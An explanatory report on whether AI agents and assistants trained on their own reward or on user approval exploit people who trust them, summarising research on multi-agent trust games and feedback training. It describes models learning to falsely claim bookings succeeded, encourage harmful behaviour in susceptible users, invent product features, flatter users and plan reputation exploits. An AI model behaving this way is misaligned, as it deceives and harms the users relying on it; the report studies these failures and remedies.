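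| Move | After doing well | After doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Give up coins | −0.1 + 0.27 = 0.17 | −0.1 − 0.27 = −0.37 |
| Take coins | 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17 | 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 |

Ordinary training would favour taking coins in both columns. With the added term, it favours giving after good treatment and taking after bad treatment, which is roughly tit for tat.

The formula follows from the assumption that the other player also tends to choose moves that are valuable to itself. If the agent is generous after its partner has helped it, helping becomes more valuable to the partner, so the partner will help more often. The agent is still trained to maximise its own reward, but the training now accounts for how its behaviour affects the partner.

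Agents become greedy as before if the strength β is too small. If it is too large, the added term can dominate, and agents can then increase that term by making their own advantages negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. The method also needs the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. To use it with real customers, a developer would have to measure what the customers gained or lost.

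### How well the trained agents shared

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with this method in eight separate runs per game. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards with sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
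| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When playing with copies of themselves, the Advantage Alignment agents earned most of the reward that greedy play would have lost. Two of the eight runs still ended in greedy behaviour. If those two earned 27.5, as greedy agents usually do, the other six averaged about 46, which is close to the reward for full cooperation.

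Greedy agents gained little from the Advantage Alignment agents, which earned 26.2 points against them, slightly less than the 27.5 they could have earned by being greedy from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, the small loss came from cooperating in the first round, before the other player had shown what it would do.

In a separate comparison with three runs, agents trained without the added term but with the rest of the method earned 29.0 points with each other, compared with 41.3 for the full method. Instructions alone were much less effective. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit for tat, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two coin and item games.

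Advantage Alignment also changed what other agents learned. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximise only its own points while playing against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The same kind of training had led to lying against GPT-OSS-120B, but here the new agent learned to cooperate because its partner punished greed and rewarded sharing. As the theory predicts, a reward-maximising agent can treat its partner well if the partner's responses mean that doing so earns it more points.

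Unconditional cooperators fared worse, scoring 37.1 points to the Advantage Alignment agents' 44.9. They still gained from the partnership, since play between greedy players would have given them only 27.5, but they got less than an equal share, which is the weak form of exploitation. Nothing in the update specifically protects a partner who never retaliates, and the ordinary term still favours whatever earns the agent more.

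The two failed runs may account for much of this gap. If they treated the cooperators as the ordinary greedy agents did, the other six runs averaged about 43 points for each side. In the similar game without messages, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 on average and the unconditional cooperators 102.7. The same calculation, leaving out two greedy runs, still gives about 131 and 114. Even agents that had learned to reciprocate seem to have taken some advantage of partners who trusted them unconditionally.

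### How far this carries over to users

These games put less at risk than a real trust game does, because nobody has to hand anything over first. In Trust-and-Split, both players propose at once, and a player who distrusts its partner can ask for all ten coins and be guaranteed at least five. The players also swap positions from round to round and see afterwards whether their partner lied, while an assistant's users usually do neither. An agent trained on its own reward would therefore have more opportunity to exploit a user than to exploit its partner in these games.

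The trained models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. All the results for Advantage Alignment come from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the method on another model, OLMo 3 7B, without adjusting the settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began producing malformed text.

No people played against any of these agents. GPT-OSS-120B accepted a false claim that scissors beat rock, but most people would notice that error. Errors about washing machines, tax rules or a medical test would be much harder for them to notice, because they rely on the assistant when they don't know the answer.

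## Do assistants trained on user approval take advantage of users who rely on them?

People are in the investor's position when they act on an assistant's advice before they know how good it is. Their stake is the money, time or health they risk by following the advice, and their repayment is any benefit they get from it.

Unlike MAX, the assistant doesn't keep what the user loses. Its training may reward it for a thumbs-up, a high rating or a purchase, while the user's loss may benefit a shop, an airline or nobody. There is no repayment share to calculate, so the test for the strong form of exploitation is whether the user ends up worse off than if they had ignored the advice, and for the weak form, whether they end up worse off than if the advice had been honest.

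As before, bad advice is exploitation only if it serves the assistant's reward or its developer's income. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, similarly defines deception as a signal that leads the receiver to a false belief, on which the receiver reasonably acts in a way that benefits the sender. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead, and it excludes hallucinations, which are errors that don't benefit the system. An invented product feature could therefore be deception or hallucination, depending on whether inventing it earns the assistant a reward.

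### How a false answer can earn the better rating

Suppose a buyer wants a washing machine that also dries clothes, and none of the three on sale does. The assistant can admit this or claim that one of them has a dryer. The ratings in the table, from 1 to 5, are invented.

| Answer | Rating right after the chat | Rating a week later | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: none of them dries | 3 | 4 | keeps the money |
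| False: one of them dries | 4 | 1 | has paid for the wrong machine |

Ratings given right after the chat average 3.5. The false answer scores half a point above this average and the honest one half a point below, so an algorithm that reinforces above-average answers makes the false one more likely. Ratings given a week later average 2.5, and the honest answer scores 1.5 points above that, so the same algorithm would make the honest answer more likely.

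Some buyers will notice the lie before rating the chat. If a fraction q of them do, and give the chat a 1 instead of a 4, the false answer earns 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q on average. This is more than the honest answer's 3 as long as q is below 1/3, so training on immediate ratings favours the lie even if a quarter of buyers notice it.

### What a model learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training can produce such answers without anyone suggesting them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each batch of conversations, the algorithm made the model more likely to give responses like those that got a thumbs-up and less likely to give responses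 like those that got a thumbs-down. The updated model then held the next batch.

The users wanted help with a booking, support with a personal problem, advice on whether to try something harmful, or answers to political questions. Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings after only a few rounds of training.

The booking setting is the closest to a trust game. The assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. The simulated reaction is also plausible, since most people would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked.

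In the personal-support setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users in which only some were susceptible. These users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while the others approved of sound advice. Each conversation included some background on the user, which in the main version suggested that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the others appropriate advice. The researchers report that the result holds without the hint about gullibility or dependence.

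A small calculation shows why a model would single out so few people. Suppose susceptible users give 5 for encouragement and 3 for sound advice, while the others give 1 and 4. The average rating is then:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 3 = 3.98
- encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08
- encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 5 = 4.02

Targeting earns the most, but it raises the average by only 0.04. A developer watching the average would barely notice the change and would probably take it for an improvement.

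Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the personal-support setting hardly decreased, although the model did better on standard safety tests. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The filter let through borderline conversations, which the model could learn from.

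Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change even in the most harmful models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

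No real users took part, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users reacting this way would be enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiments can't show whether an assistant would earn a user's trust and later abuse it, as MAX did.

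### Asking for the rating after the consequences

In the washing-machine example, waiting a week reversed the ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of delay changes what an assistant learns. It simulated a shop in which each customer had a requirement and chose among three products with eight features each. The assistant could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them and sometimes couldn't see the price either.

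A larger language model played the customer and chose between two conversations. In one version of the training, it chose as soon as the conversations ended. In the other, which used hindsight feedback, it was first given a simulation of what the customer did next and how the purchase turned out.

As the assistant trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual benefit fell below zero. In one case, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, though neither did. When it trained on hindsight feedback, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when the assistant recommended restaurants or courses.

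They then recruited 200 people to shop, 100 with each of the two assistants. To measure benefit, they gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
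|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

Participants who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, which is the strong form of exploitation. Yet they rated it about as highly as the other group rated its assistant; with 100 people per group, the 0.05-point difference could easily be due to chance. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited.

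People couldn't tell they were being misled when they gave these ratings, so the ratings don't show that they prefer it. A developer comparing the two assistants by immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. Training on the simulated customer's preferences had made the assistant more likely to make false claims, but training on real people's ratings might have had a weaker effect.

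Liang and colleagues explain the effect by noting that a user who rates an assistant immediately is partly predicting how things will turn out. The assistant's own words shape that prediction, so it can raise its reward by making the user too optimistic. In their method, the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is wrong.

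The study is the best evidence from people in this area, but it has clear limits. The participants spent no money of their own, chose their questions from a short menu and received answers the researchers had generated in advance. Even in hindsight, raters can also miss the weak form of exploitation. Suppose an assistant steers a buyer to a suitable machine for $800 when another suitable one costs $400, which gives a benefit score of 0.5 instead of 1. The participants learned only whether their purchase met the requirement, and a buyer who knew only that would probably still be satisfied. Raters need to know what the alternatives were to catch this.

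### Models trained to win customers

Many businesses will want their assistants to make sales, which measure the benefit to users less directly than users' own ratings of the help they received. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers read two pitches for the same product, and each model learned to write more like the one the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

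| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading pitches, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

Some trained models made claims about products that the product descriptions didn't support, despite instructions to be truthful. For example, one described a watch case as soft silicone, though its product description didn't mention silicone.

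The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the Llama training. The 14.0% rise was also from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27 among 1,024 products. The largest relative increase, 57%, was in a Qwen model that hardly won more customers than before, so the false claims probably weren't what sold the products. But misrepresentation also rose in all four cases when El and Zou repeated the experiment with differently described customers, in one case from 2.44% to 3.58%. The direction is consistent, although in half of the eight comparisons the change was smaller than the variation between repeated checks.

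The results for the other two tasks are less consistent. Qwen's rate of false claims rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after it was trained to win attention on social media, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training to win votes increased disinformation by about a quarter with the original audience, but there was no increase on average when the audience was described differently.

El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The persuasiveness the model learned from simulated customers carried over to real people. But nobody bought anything, so the experiment can't show how much the false claims would have harmed buyers.

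Other researchers have trained agents directly for profit. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller with 30 billion parameters bargained with simulated buyers, and its average reward rose from −0.329 to 0.407 during training, above the 0.309 scored by GPT-5.4, a much larger model. It learned to reject low opening offers early in training and to make effective counter-offers later. This is hard bargaining, which can cost the buyer money without any deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which evaluated and fine-tuned bargaining agents, reports strategic deception and warns that it could also appear in agents trained and deployed to maximise financial gain. However, unlike buyers who know they are haggling with a seller, users who ask an assistant for advice usually don't expect it to look after its own interests.

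### Models that nobody trained to sell

A company can also give an existing model a commercial role without further training. Any resulting bias comes from the role and what the model already learned, so it isn't evidence about training for profit.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) placed language models as sellers in a simulated market where only reputation protected buyers. Nobody told the sellers to exploit weaknesses in the system. When the researchers probed their intentions, every seller planned to take advantage of the final rounds, as the theory predicts. About 63% intended to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the early rounds, before buyers had enough feedback. These figures measure the sellers' intentions, not how much buyers lost.

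*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A user's request of about thirty tokens (some twenty words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve, except when the products were harmful. Its authors don't expect informed users or comparison services to solve the problem of harmful products. The bias in these models seems shallow if one sentence can remove it, but it may not be shallow in a model that has learned from thousands of successful sales.

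Users can only make such a request if they suspect a bias. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should be distinct from ordinary answers and shouldn't influence them. But the paper also cites Tang and colleagues, who found that users can fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot discloses them. Separating advertisements also wouldn't be enough to prevent bias if the developer rewarded ordinary answers that led to purchases.

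### Training on the reactions of real users

The best public evidence from a deployed assistant comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama partly on the heart emojis, or "Love" reactions, that users of Meta AI can attach to its messages. They first trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then trained three models, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of the three and compared the reactions across at least a million prompts per model.

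The small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. With the larger weight, helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on paid experts' judgements, fell from 1.53 to 1.28. Such scores have no natural zero, so the 16% drop means little as a percentage. In the statistical model behind the scores, a gap of 0.25 means the experts would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

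Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so a false but warmly worded answer could score as high as a true one.

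About one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. But the training changed the assistant's manner towards everyone, including the great majority who never react. The experiment shows that users' actual approval can rise while helpfulness, as judged by experts, falls, but it doesn't show exploitation because nobody measured whether users ended up worse off.

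In the same year, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained too heavily on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

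OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI released the update even though expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour.

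This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, and it includes neither an experiment that isolates the cause nor an estimate of how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were harmed. Still, it describes the same mechanism as the simulations, in one of the world's most widely used assistants.

Newer models still flatter users. In a 2026 analysis quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% when the conversation was about relationships and 38% when it was about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, and the figures don't measure how much of the behaviour comes from training on approval.

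### Don't dissatisfied users leave?

If bad advice drives users away, a developer that wants to keep them should have good reason to train for their real benefit, and approval might be a fair measure of it. There is some evidence for this. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the provider and the user share some interests, because a system that is too biased discourages people from using it. But people who like chatbots may both react more and return more often, and returning doesn't prove that the advice was good.

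The argument is strongest when users can see the problem immediately. The updated GPT-4o flattered people so openly that they complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew it. Users would notice just as easily if an assistant kept saying goodbye.

Users may react when the harm appears later, but by then their rating is already in the training data. In the study by Liang and colleagues, participants who had used the assistant trained on immediate feedback rated it much lower once they knew the outcome. A traveller who finds at the airport that there is no booking will probably stop using the assistant. But if the developer trains only on ratings of individual conversations, losing that user doesn't count against the false answer. It may even raise the assistant's average rating, because people who leave no longer rate it, while those who haven't noticed a problem still do.

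Some losses never become visible. Someone who follows poor medical advice and recovers slowly can't know how quickly better advice would have helped. Users who trust an assistant are also less likely to check its answers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) builds this assumption into its simulated customers, who all have the same tools for looking up a company's policy but use them less readily if they trust the agent. In the earlier example, trust lowers q, the share of users who spot a false answer before they rate it.

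Other users see what the assistant is doing and like it. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the susceptible users wanted encouragement and approved when they got it. Such users have no reason to leave, and every thumbs-up they give makes the harmful answers more likely.

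## Which training objectives make an agent share?

A developer who doesn't want an agent to profit from people's trust can change its reward to include the user's earnings, or to penalise inequality or rule-breaking. One way to compare these options is to ask what a trustee would do under each in a round it knows is the last. Repaying then can't earn the trustee anything later, so it repays only if the objective itself favours repayment.

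### What each objective favours in the last round

If the investor sends all 20 units in the last of the ten rounds, the trustee holds 60 units and the investor has none. Each unit the trustee repays then moves one unit from its own earnings to the investor's. The table gives the reward for three possible repayments in this case under six objectives.

| What the reward counts | Repay 0 | Repay 30 | Repay 60 |
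|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of both players' earnings | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Own earnings + 0.5 × investor's earnings | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Own earnings + 1.5 × investor's earnings | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Own earnings − 0.6 × lead over the investor | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Only the gap between the two, as a penalty | −60 | 0 | −60 |

An agent rewarded for its own earnings loses 1 for every unit it repays, so it repays nothing, as MAX did.

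The two players' earnings in a round add up to 20 + 2x for an investment of x, whatever the trustee repays. In the last round, an agent rewarded for this sum is therefore indifferent to how much it repays, and its choice depends on habits it learned in earlier rounds or on chance. Earlier in the game it has a reason to keep the investor's trust, because each additional unit invested adds 2 to the sum, but it has no reason to divide the money fairly. In the three-round example, the sum was the same with the forward-looking maximiser as with the partner who always repaid half, although the investor earned 30 units less with the maximiser.

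Language models trained to maximise the sum of the players' rewards shared almost perfectly in Trust-and-Split. However, giving up a coin in that game could raise the total, whereas repaying money in the trust game creates no new value.

If the trustee's reward is its own earnings plus a weight w times the investor's, each unit it repays changes the reward by −1 + w. The trustee repays everything if w is above 1 and nothing if w is below 1. No value of w makes it prefer to repay half, and raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 switches it from repaying nothing to repaying everything.

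The weight w that an agent must put on the other player's reward before it cooperates depends on the game. In one common version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so any w above 1/3 is enough. An agent with w = 0.5 would cooperate reliably in this game but keep everything in the last round of the trust game. A developer who tested it only on the prisoner's dilemma would wrongly expect it to share in the trust game too.

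*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures the same thing differently. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and passes the rest to the others. A game's "self-interest level" is the highest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate, which is 3/4 for the prisoner's dilemma above. In the last round of the trust game, the trustee prefers to repay only if s is below 1/2. At s = 1/2, each agent's reward is half of the total, so the trustee is indifferent.

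Even if the weight on the investor's earnings, w, is too small to change what the trustee does in the last round, it can still make the trustee share earlier. Against the forgiving investor in the ten-round example, the selfish trustee did best by alternately taking everything and repairing the damage. Every two rounds, this earned the trustee 66 units and the investor 22, whereas repaying half both times would have earned each of them 60. With w = 0.2, alternating scores 66 + 4.4 = 70.4 and repaying half scores 60 + 12 = 72. The agent therefore repays half until the last round, when it keeps everything, and the investor's total rises from 113 to 265.

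### How inequity aversion leads to an equal split

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. With two players, the reward is:

own earnings − a × (amount by which the agent is behind) − b × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

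Hughes and colleagues compare the a term to envy and the b term to guilt. A trustee holding 60 units is far ahead of the investor, so only b matters at first. Each unit it repays costs it 1 and closes the gap by 2, because the investor gains the unit the trustee loses. Its reward therefore changes by −1 + 2b per unit, so it repays nothing if b is below 1/2. If b is above 1/2, it repays until the two hold equal amounts, because repaying more would cost it money and put it behind.

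Unlike a fixed weight on the investor's earnings, this objective can therefore produce an intermediate share. But investors still lose money under an equal split if they send between 5 and 10 units.

### Why closing the gap isn't the same as doing well by the user

Suppose the reward counts only the gap between the two players' final amounts, as the FAIR agent's did. If the investor sends 5 of the 20 units and the trustee repays nothing, both end with 15. If the investor sends 20 and the trustee repays half, both end with 30. The gap is zero and the agent's reward is the same in both cases, although the investor ends with twice as much in the second. An agent with this objective has no reason to earn larger investments except to gain more control over the gap.

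Fehr and Schmidt's formula avoids this problem because it also counts the agent's own earnings. When both players earn the same amount, it gives 15 in the first case and 30 in the second, so the trustee benefits when the investor trusts it more.

An agent can also reduce inequality by destroying what the other side has. In one game by Hughes and colleagues, two players collected apples in separate rooms, and one started with twice as many as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed all the apples the richer player hadn't yet collected. Agents averse to having less than the other player pressed it, although this gained them no apples. Similarly, if a developer penalised an assistant for serving some users better than others, the assistant might give the best-served users worse service instead of improving service for the rest.

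### How inequity-averse agents behaved

Another of the apple games resembles the trustee's last decision. One player had all the apples and could press a button to send those it hadn't eaten to the other player. An ordinary reward-maximising agent never pressed the button. As the formula predicts, agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often, even though this could only reduce their own earnings.

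Hughes and colleagues focused mainly on larger groups. In their Cleanup game, five agents earned rewards by picking apples, which grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted water supply. Cleaning earned nothing, and ordinary agents failed to cooperate. When all five agents were averse to earning more than the others, two of them regularly cleaned and the group earned far more. But this worked only when most of the group had the same aversion, and they describe these "guilty" agents as "quite exploitable".

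In the Harvest game, agents destroyed the future crop if they picked apples too fast. A single agent averse to having less than the others prevented this by fining those who took too much. Each fine took 1 from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target. The group harvested sustainably but lost much of its gain to fines, which again shows that less inequality needn't make a group better off.

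These agents did best with a = 5 and b = 0.05. In a single round of the trust game, b = 0.05 would be far too low, because repaying a unit would lower the agent's reward by 1 and reduce the penalty by only 0.1. But in the apple games, the agents kept a fading record of past rewards and were penalised again at every time step, so a lead of one apple reduced an agent's reward by more than 0.05 in total. A weight that works in one game may therefore fail in another.

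In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) applied the same two weights to a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents didn't cooperate. In this version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Defecting against a cooperator gains 1 and puts the defector 3 ahead, which incurs a penalty of 3b. The penalty outweighs the gain only if b is above 1/3. With b = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.15, so the formula predicts the failure. The result suggests that the weights need careful tuning, but it is little evidence about whether inequity aversion could work with a suitable weight.

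### Rewarding an agent for following a rule

A reward can also depend on what the agent does instead of how the money ends up. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0. They compared four rewards:

- the model's own points
- a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and otherwise 0, which they call "deontological" because it is about duty
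- the sum of both players' points, which they call "utilitarian"
- the model's own points together with the penalty of 3

The model rewarded for its own points learned to defect, even against a partner playing tit for tat. Over many rounds, defecting against that partner earns about 1 point per round, while cooperating earns 3, so the training probably gave little weight to later rounds. In effect, the model played every round as if it were the last, which makes the comparison with the other rewards more useful.

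The model trained only on the penalty for defecting against cooperators avoided doing so nearly 100% of the time. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the reward didn't require it. The model trained on the sum of both players' points learned mutual cooperation. The one trained on its own points and the penalty cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against cooperators. All the models were trained with a prompt asking which action would earn the highest possible score, so the moral rewards overcame a conflicting instruction.

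Tennant and colleagues also rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then gave them a moral reward for another 500. When tested, these models behaved much like those trained only on the moral reward. This suggests that developers who discover the problem late may still be able to correct it, at least in a game this simple.

In the trust game, the equivalent rule might be to return at least half of the tripled investment. If the agent is also rewarded for its own earnings, it follows the rule in the last round only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain from keeping everything. That gain is 15 units after an investment of 10 and 30 units after an investment of 20. With a fixed penalty of 20, the agent would return half to the cautious investor who sent 10 and nothing to the one who trusted it completely and sent 20. The penalty therefore has to grow with the amount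 invested.

If the reward depends only on whether the agent follows a rule, any penalty is enough to make it comply, because it gains nothing by breaking the rule. But the agent is then indifferent to everything the rule doesn't mention. An assistant penalised only for false claims about products could still recommend an overpriced washing machine and describe it accurately.

The advantage of a rule is that the developer doesn't need to know the user's earnings. Tennant and colleagues point out that their rule requires only a memory of the partner's last move, whereas calculating the sum requires both players' payoffs. Similarly, a developer can check an assistant's claim against a product description without tracking what happens to the buyer after the purchase.

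Developers can also work out which choices an objective would recommend and train a model to imitate them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves after the other, as a trustee does. It used one set of choices for a purely self-interested player and another for a morally motivated one. This method could let developers specify the last-round repayment directly, even for an objective that leaves the agent indifferent.

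### An agent rewarded for what people earned

The best evidence with human participants comes from Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. They trained an agent with much the same method that produced MAX, including simulated players that imitated people, but rewarded it for the total amount the people took home rather than for its own earnings.

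In this multiplayer trust game, the agent managed a pool of 200 units and decided each round how much to give to each of four people. They could return any part of what they received, and the pool gained 1.4 times the amount they returned, up to its maximum of 200. If people returned about 71% of what they received, the pool stayed level. If they returned much less, it ran out and the agent had nothing left to give.

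The agent was in the investor's position, because it handed over resources first and the people then decided how much to return. It never had to choose, as a trustee does, whether to keep or return what someone had entrusted to it. It also gained nothing from money left in the pool, which was lost when the game ended. The experiment shows that training on people's earnings can produce an agent that benefits them, but it doesn't test whether such an agent would repay people who trusted it.

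In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each of four allocation policies. An equal allocation encouraged people to free-ride, and the pool usually collapsed. An allocation proportional to each person's last contribution permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing. In 60% of these games somebody was still playing at the end, but never all four players. The trained agent was more successful than either policy or a mixture of the two. It produced a total about 150% higher than the proportional policy did, and it distributed earnings more equally. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional policy.

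The agent typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It shared more equally when the pool was full and was stricter when the pool was low. Its reward didn't include equality, but keeping more people in the game helped the pool recover, so equality and high total earnings often went together.

An agent trained to maximise the total won't always share, because the total doesn't change if it takes 10 units from one user and gives them to another. When Koster and colleagues compared a retrained agent with a simple rule modelled on the original agent, the retrained agent produced a higher total but more inequality. Players clearly preferred the rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. However, the researchers had explained how the rule worked but had told players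 only what the agent aimed to achieve, which may account for some of the preference.

In a final experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, either with the retrained agent or under the proportional policy. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the agent and fell under the proportional policy. Over three games, people didn't learn to take advantage of the agent. All the participants came from the UK and the US, and Koster and colleagues caution that the same principles might not work in more natural settings.

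A trustee with this reward would gain 1 for every unit it repaid, so it would return everything in the last round. A company that earns its income from commissions could hardly use this objective unchanged, because the agent would give the commission away too.

### Can an agent share without seeing the other side's reward?

Most of these objectives require a value for the other player's earnings. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that estimates those earnings from its own experience. The agent learns to predict its partner's response to each move it could make. It then uses its own reward estimates to calculate what it would earn in its partner's place, multiplies that amount by a weight, and adds the result to its estimate for the move.

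The following calculation is for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 and a weight of 1.

| Agent's move | If it expects cooperation | If it expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Defect | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating scores higher in both columns, so two such agents cooperate with each other. In the experiments they reached full cooperation quickly and kept it up. But an agent that cooperates whatever it expects the other agent to do is easy to exploit. Against an agent trained on its own points with PPO, a standard algorithm, it earned 0.7 points per round while the selfish agent earned 3.7. The cooperating agent would have earned 1 by always defecting.

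Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second, hostile policy, for which it subtracts the partner's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much worse its partner treats it than a cooperative partner would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then tries cooperating again. The PPO agent learned to cooperate too when playing against this agent. Together they earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when two PPO agents played each other.

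Switching helped less in a small version of the Cleanup game, where the main difficulty was coordinating the work. The agent that always cooperated achieved a slightly higher total with the PPO agent than the switching agent did (18 compared with 16), although results varied a lot between runs.

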